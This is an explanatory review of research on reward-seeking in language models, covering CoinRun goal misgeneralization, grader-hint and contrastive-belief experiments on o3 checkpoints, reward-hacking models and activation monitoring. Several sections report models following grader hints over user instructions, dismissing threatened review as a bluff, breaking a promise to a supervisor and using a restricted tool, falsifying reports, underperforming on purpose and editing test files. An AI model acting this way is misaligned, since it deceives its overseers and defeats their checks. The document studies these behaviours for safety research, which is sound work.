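People can also understand fitness without pursuing it. Some know the concept but never consider donating sperm or eggs. Their desires came from taste, touch, affection and the experiences of a lifetime, and learning about fitness later did not replace those desires. A language model, by contrast, has a concept of reward before training on reward begins, so its later aims can form around that concept, whereas human aims never formed around fitness.

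Having the concept of a grader does not by itself determine how often a model acts on it. Suppose a model has the concept in every attempt, reasons about its grader in 20% of them, and changes its answer as a result in a tenth of those. The concept then affects 2% of its attempts, and training will tend to increase that share only if the changes raise the score.

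## What experiments on trained policies have found

Researchers use dissociation tests to find out whether a model acts on its concept of a grader. They ran an early one on an agent in a video game and have since devised others for language models.

### The coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional game of running and jumping past obstacles. The agent started each level at the left and got a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was next to the right-hand wall. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

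Langosco and colleagues counted failures of ability, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from failures in which it used its ability to reach the wall but missed the coin. The second kind became rarer as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that even limited variety in coin placement could be enough. Agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere.

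The number of coins an agent collects can overstate how much it pursues them. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right still got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. A coin often lies on the way to the wall, and the trained agent's extra 3.63 percentage points could come from being better at avoiding lava and monsters. When the trained agent missed a coin, it kept going right.

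Reward moved together with the coin, so an agent that ran past the coin was pursuing neither. CoinRun therefore adds an artificial policy to the existence proof. It is much weaker evidence about large language models, because the game agent started with no concept of reward to pursue. The experiment also can't show whether an agent that chases coins everywhere would stop if coins no longer gave reward, because it never separates the two.

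The remedy may not carry over either. Varied levels cured the habit of running right because that habit now earned less than chasing coins. A language model that correctly works out what its grader wants earns full marks however varied the tasks are, so Højmark and colleagues doubt that variety alone would remove reward-seeking. (The toy model in *Physics of RL* even predicts that variety can strengthen it.)

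### Hints about reward

The simplest equivalent of moving the coin is to tell a language model that its grader rewards something other than what its user asked for. Højmark and colleagues asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 (a copy of the model saved late in training) for an odd number, but the prompt also included metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader, disregarded the request and answered 4.

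Researchers used a similar toy environment to follow the change over o3's training. They counted how often each version gave the number that a hint marked as rewarded, despite a plain instruction to do otherwise. A late checkpoint did so more often than either an early one or the finished o3, which had gone through safety training. This remained true when they reworded the instructions. When they wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a nearly unreadable programming language, the late checkpoint still decoded and followed it.

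Warnings in the prompt reduced this behaviour but did not stop it. The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when warned that doing so would be misaligned, or that humans would review its reasoning if it did. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

Such reasoning makes the results hard to interpret, because the model is responding to its belief about why someone wrote the prompt. That belief can also lead it to the opposite choice. In one hand-picked transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and submitted code in the style that users preferred, which a model devoted to its users would also have done.

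### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The main experiment of Højmark and colleagues avoids putting the grader's preference in the prompt. They first wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which some party prefers one of two coding styles, and a language model expanded each description into about 4,600 memos, news articles, papers and other documents. The styles are matters of taste:

- building a list in a single expression (a "comprehension") or with a loop
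- putting text in double or single quotation marks
- catching errors or letting the program stop when one occurs

One copy of the model under study trains on documents in which OpenAI's automated grader favors the first style and another party favors the second. Another copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. The other party is language model users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. European Union law serves as a control because a model has little reason to consider it while coding. The documents describe only each party's preferences, because if they also described AI models adopting a style, the copies might just imitate those models.

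Giving the grader and a second party opposite preferences solved a problem that had ruined earlier attempts. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law favored comprehensions and mentioning no one else's preference. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. A model that cares about users could likewise infer that users want whatever graders reward, but it can't easily do so when the documents say that users want the opposite.

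In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same researchers define the grader gap as

gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

- f is one of the two styles, such as comprehensions.
- G is the grader and D is the opposing party.
- The rate is the share of a copy's programs that use f.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed D and about zero for a model that ignored both.

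The researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting and averaging over styles. This keeps a very common style from appearing impossible to change. A rise from 98% to 99% is 0.70 in log-odds, which is larger than the 0.41 for a rise from 50% to 60%.

### Models with known aims

If the method works, it should give the right answer for a model whose aim the experimenters already know. Højmark and colleagues made three such models from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had the original model carry out tasks on behalf of users, the grader or the leadership, kept the runs in which its final action suited that party, and removed the instruction from its recorded reasoning. They then trained a copy on each set of runs, so that each copy learned to please one party without being told to.

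On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points on comprehensions. Across four kinds of coding tests, nearly all the gaps had the expected sign.

The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader over users on three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to the model itself, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing training had taken hold least well. Training had still moved the model towards users compared with the original. Their explanation is plausible, but they reached it after seeing the result. A small gap is therefore poor evidence of whom a model serves. Comparing two versions of one model is safer, since any bias in the documents affects both versions.

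### Fourteen coding tests during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The four parties form six pairs, and each pair required three styles in two directions, so the researchers trained 36 separate copies of every checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 kinds of coding task. Ten of these included a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but for this measurement they looked only at the style of the code.

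Across the 14 tests, the average gap in the grader's favour over each of the three other parties grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. For each party, the researchers' estimated probability that the rise was real rounded to 1.000. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, because better absorption should also have made the copies more responsive to users and leadership.

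The gap between grader and users clearly rose on short Python tasks. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, it more likely fell, since the probability that it had risen was only 0.171. On the ten added tasks, the probability of a rise was above 0.95 for 20 of the 30 pairings with the grader. Højmark and colleagues do not know why some tests show a weaker trend, but the copies may have recalled the documents less often on those tests.

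The result shows that reward-seeking can grow during reinforcement learning. Because all four checkpoints come from one training run, it does not show how much of the growth depends on the variety of tasks, the accuracy of the graders or the amount of training. Testing the prediction about variety would take at least two runs that differed in task variety.

### A promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants.

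The test gives the model a programming task that it can finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary access, it has to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint promised not to use the tool and then used it. I added the log-odds to make the two rows easier to compare.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
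|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise in most runs. Believing that the grader rewards completion left that rate about the same, while believing that the grader rewards honesty lowered it to 9%. The late checkpoint therefore usually kept its promise when it thought the grader wanted that, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task done.

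At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below the baseline. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whichever party favoured it. If so, only the 16-point difference between the copies can reflect the grader. Some of that difference could be chance variation between training runs, since each figure comes from a single pair of copies. When the researchers trained a smaller model five times on overlapping samples of documents, its use of comprehensions varied by up to 6 points. Variation of that size could matter for a 16-point gap but would hardly affect a 78-point one.

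In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a regulatory report. The gap was again small early on and large late.

The late checkpoint comes close to representing the criterion in the strict sense. Its behaviour changed with its belief about the grader while the task stayed the same, so the belief guided what it did. The belief was also false, since the researchers had invented the grader's preferences. Because the model's internal state can be wrong about the grader and cause mistakes when it is, it represents the grader in a way that a bird's response to a familiar call may not represent a brother. However, the model represents the grader's judgement, and the results don't require it to have any concept of the reward, the number that multiplies its updates.

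The experiments don't establish how often this happens in ordinary work. The researchers left out two features of the usual training recipe that make implanted beliefs less intrusive, so that the beliefs would come up readily. The gaps they measured therefore show what a model does with a fresh and prominent belief about its grader. The gaps also come mostly from short programming tasks, and from checkpoints that no customer used.

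### Models trained to cheat

A model that cheats on tests may be acting from habit, for example by marking difficult tests as "skip" because this worked before. The contrastive method can help distinguish such a habit from reward-seeking, because a habit of skipping tests gives no reason to expect the model's use of loops to depend on whether a grader favors them.

Redwood Research used reinforcement learning to train two models on programming tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues, who had no part in this training, then measured the grader gap on comprehensions in short Python tasks.

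| Model | Average gap before reward-hacking training | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than the trick. Redwood's researchers had also independently got the impression that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5.

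Some cheating remained after training on the documents. On a task with one test that no honest program could pass, the gpt-oss-120b reward hacker still got that test to pass 39% of the time, compared with 16% for the original model. It almost never edited the test file any more. Instead, it wrote programs that gave the required wrong answer for that one input. Kimi K2.5 still edited the test file in 13% of runs.

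These two cases support the claim that rewarding exploits can make a model more responsive to graders in general, but they do not show that it always will. The effect on Kimi K2.5 was small, and its gaps were sometimes negative on the test with the broken promise, partly because one of the three styles almost never appeared in its output there.

### Reasoning about graders before and after safety training

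In March 2026, OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. Unlike the contrastive method, the study involves reading a model's reasoning, in this case what o3 wrote while it worked. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario, such as reasoning about hidden tests that nobody has mentioned.

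Metagaming increased during o3's capabilities training, both on tests of ability and on tests of honesty and safety. A narrower kind, in which the model said it seemed to be in an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the safety tests and stayed at zero on the ability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, because in the test with the falsified report, metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same.

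The model's actions did not worsen in step with its reasoning. In one survey about its wish for power, the rate of misaligned answers fluctuated but ended near where it began. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments over this period. This counts slightly against the argument that thinking about graders increases reward because graders make mistakes. Such thinking may also help a model do legitimate work when instructions are vague, or it may have spread without helping much.

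The effects of later training, including safety training, varied widely across tests. The table compares the last capabilities checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Runs with metagaming, late checkpoint | Runs with metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Answering questions when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
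| Reporting figures that break a legal limit | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the second test, deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions also rose, from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the third, they fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The third result may not be a success, because Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model stopped thinking about oversight or stopped writing such thoughts down. Before safety training, the model was already using odd words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers found these only by reading many transcripts.

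Written metagaming is rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, its coding tool, and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a ChatGPT sample. The two figures can't be compared because they come from different models and count different things. They also leave out any metagaming that the automatic filter missed or the model did not write down. Still, both are far below every rate in the table, which covers situations designed to make oversight matter.

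### Looking for the grader inside the network

If a model can represent its grader without mentioning it in writing, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. In game-playing policies, a forecast of reward is easy to find, because training methods such as PPO usually give the network a second output that predicts future reward. Finding the forecast is uninformative, since it is there by design and the policy may not use it to choose actions.

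For language models, the best evidence comes from Anthropic. Højmark and colleagues report that an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, simple decoders could distinguish easily exploited environments from others, and this distinction became stronger over training.

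To find out whether such information affects behaviour, Anthropic's researchers also steered the model by pushing its activations away from the direction associated with grader awareness while it worked. The model then did less of several things that the researchers believed graders had encouraged, and its reward in those training environments fell. The change in those particular behaviours suggests that the representation of the grader was affecting them, whereas lower reward alone could be a sign of general damage to the network.

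Steering had modest effects, mostly on habits of style and presentation, and did not strikingly increase bad behaviour. The awareness usually seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, though in some cases the model appeared to be acting to satisfy the grader. The representations were less active in deployment than in training. When the researchers made training environments look more like deployment, some of the behaviours changed considerably but grader awareness dropped only a little, so something else must also have been driving those behaviours.

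Another method, which uses sparse autoencoders to break activations down into many simpler features, did not find grader awareness. Anthropic's researchers think the concept may be too complex for the features they had. Højmark and colleagues point out that grader awareness is not the same as reward-seeking, since a model can notice its grader and still do what the user wants.

### Habits, contexts and motives

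Both studies of o3 have drawn criticism. One critic objected that "outside the story of the task" has no clear meaning for a language model. Unlike a board game player who has read the rules, a model has only the text in front of it and must work out who wrote it and why. Someone who plans to mark a task may well want the model to think about the marking. One of the researchers agreed that the concept is loose but said it has clear cases, such as a model that decides against cheating only because an unmentioned monitor might catch it. The study describes metagaming as harmless in itself.

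The same critic distinguished fixed habits from flexible pursuit of reward. Current models have stylistic tics that graders probably once rewarded. If a user says a tic is annoying, the model will agree and then repeat it, much as the beetles stayed on their bottles. In the critic's experience, models in everyday use have many such habits but seldom scheme to get a higher score, and they become ruthless mainly when a task looks like a graded exercise.

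The researcher replied that the contrastive experiment shows models adapting to what they believe the grader wants, which a fixed habit would not produce. The critic had already accepted this, so they now disagree about how much of ordinary use resembles the experiment. The researcher thinks models cheat fairly regularly in everyday coding. Some users suggested both could be right, because people who leave a model to work alone for hours see more cheating than people who check on it every few minutes.

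Nobody has established whether o3's late checkpoint wanted reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues designed their measure to cover both that motive and seeking approval as a means to something else, since either would lead a model to do what it thinks the grader rewards. One reader of the toy experiment with hints argued that the model's openness showed it was not a schemer, because a schemer would not risk exposure over an odd or even number. The researcher replied that a schemer might correctly expect such a small offence to have no consequences, and that the model often persuaded itself that it would not be caught or that the tester had intended it to follow the hint.

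Asking the model directly has not shown what motivates it. When asked almost anything about reward, the model reasons at length about what the tester wants it to think, and a reader can find support in that reasoning for nearly any motive.
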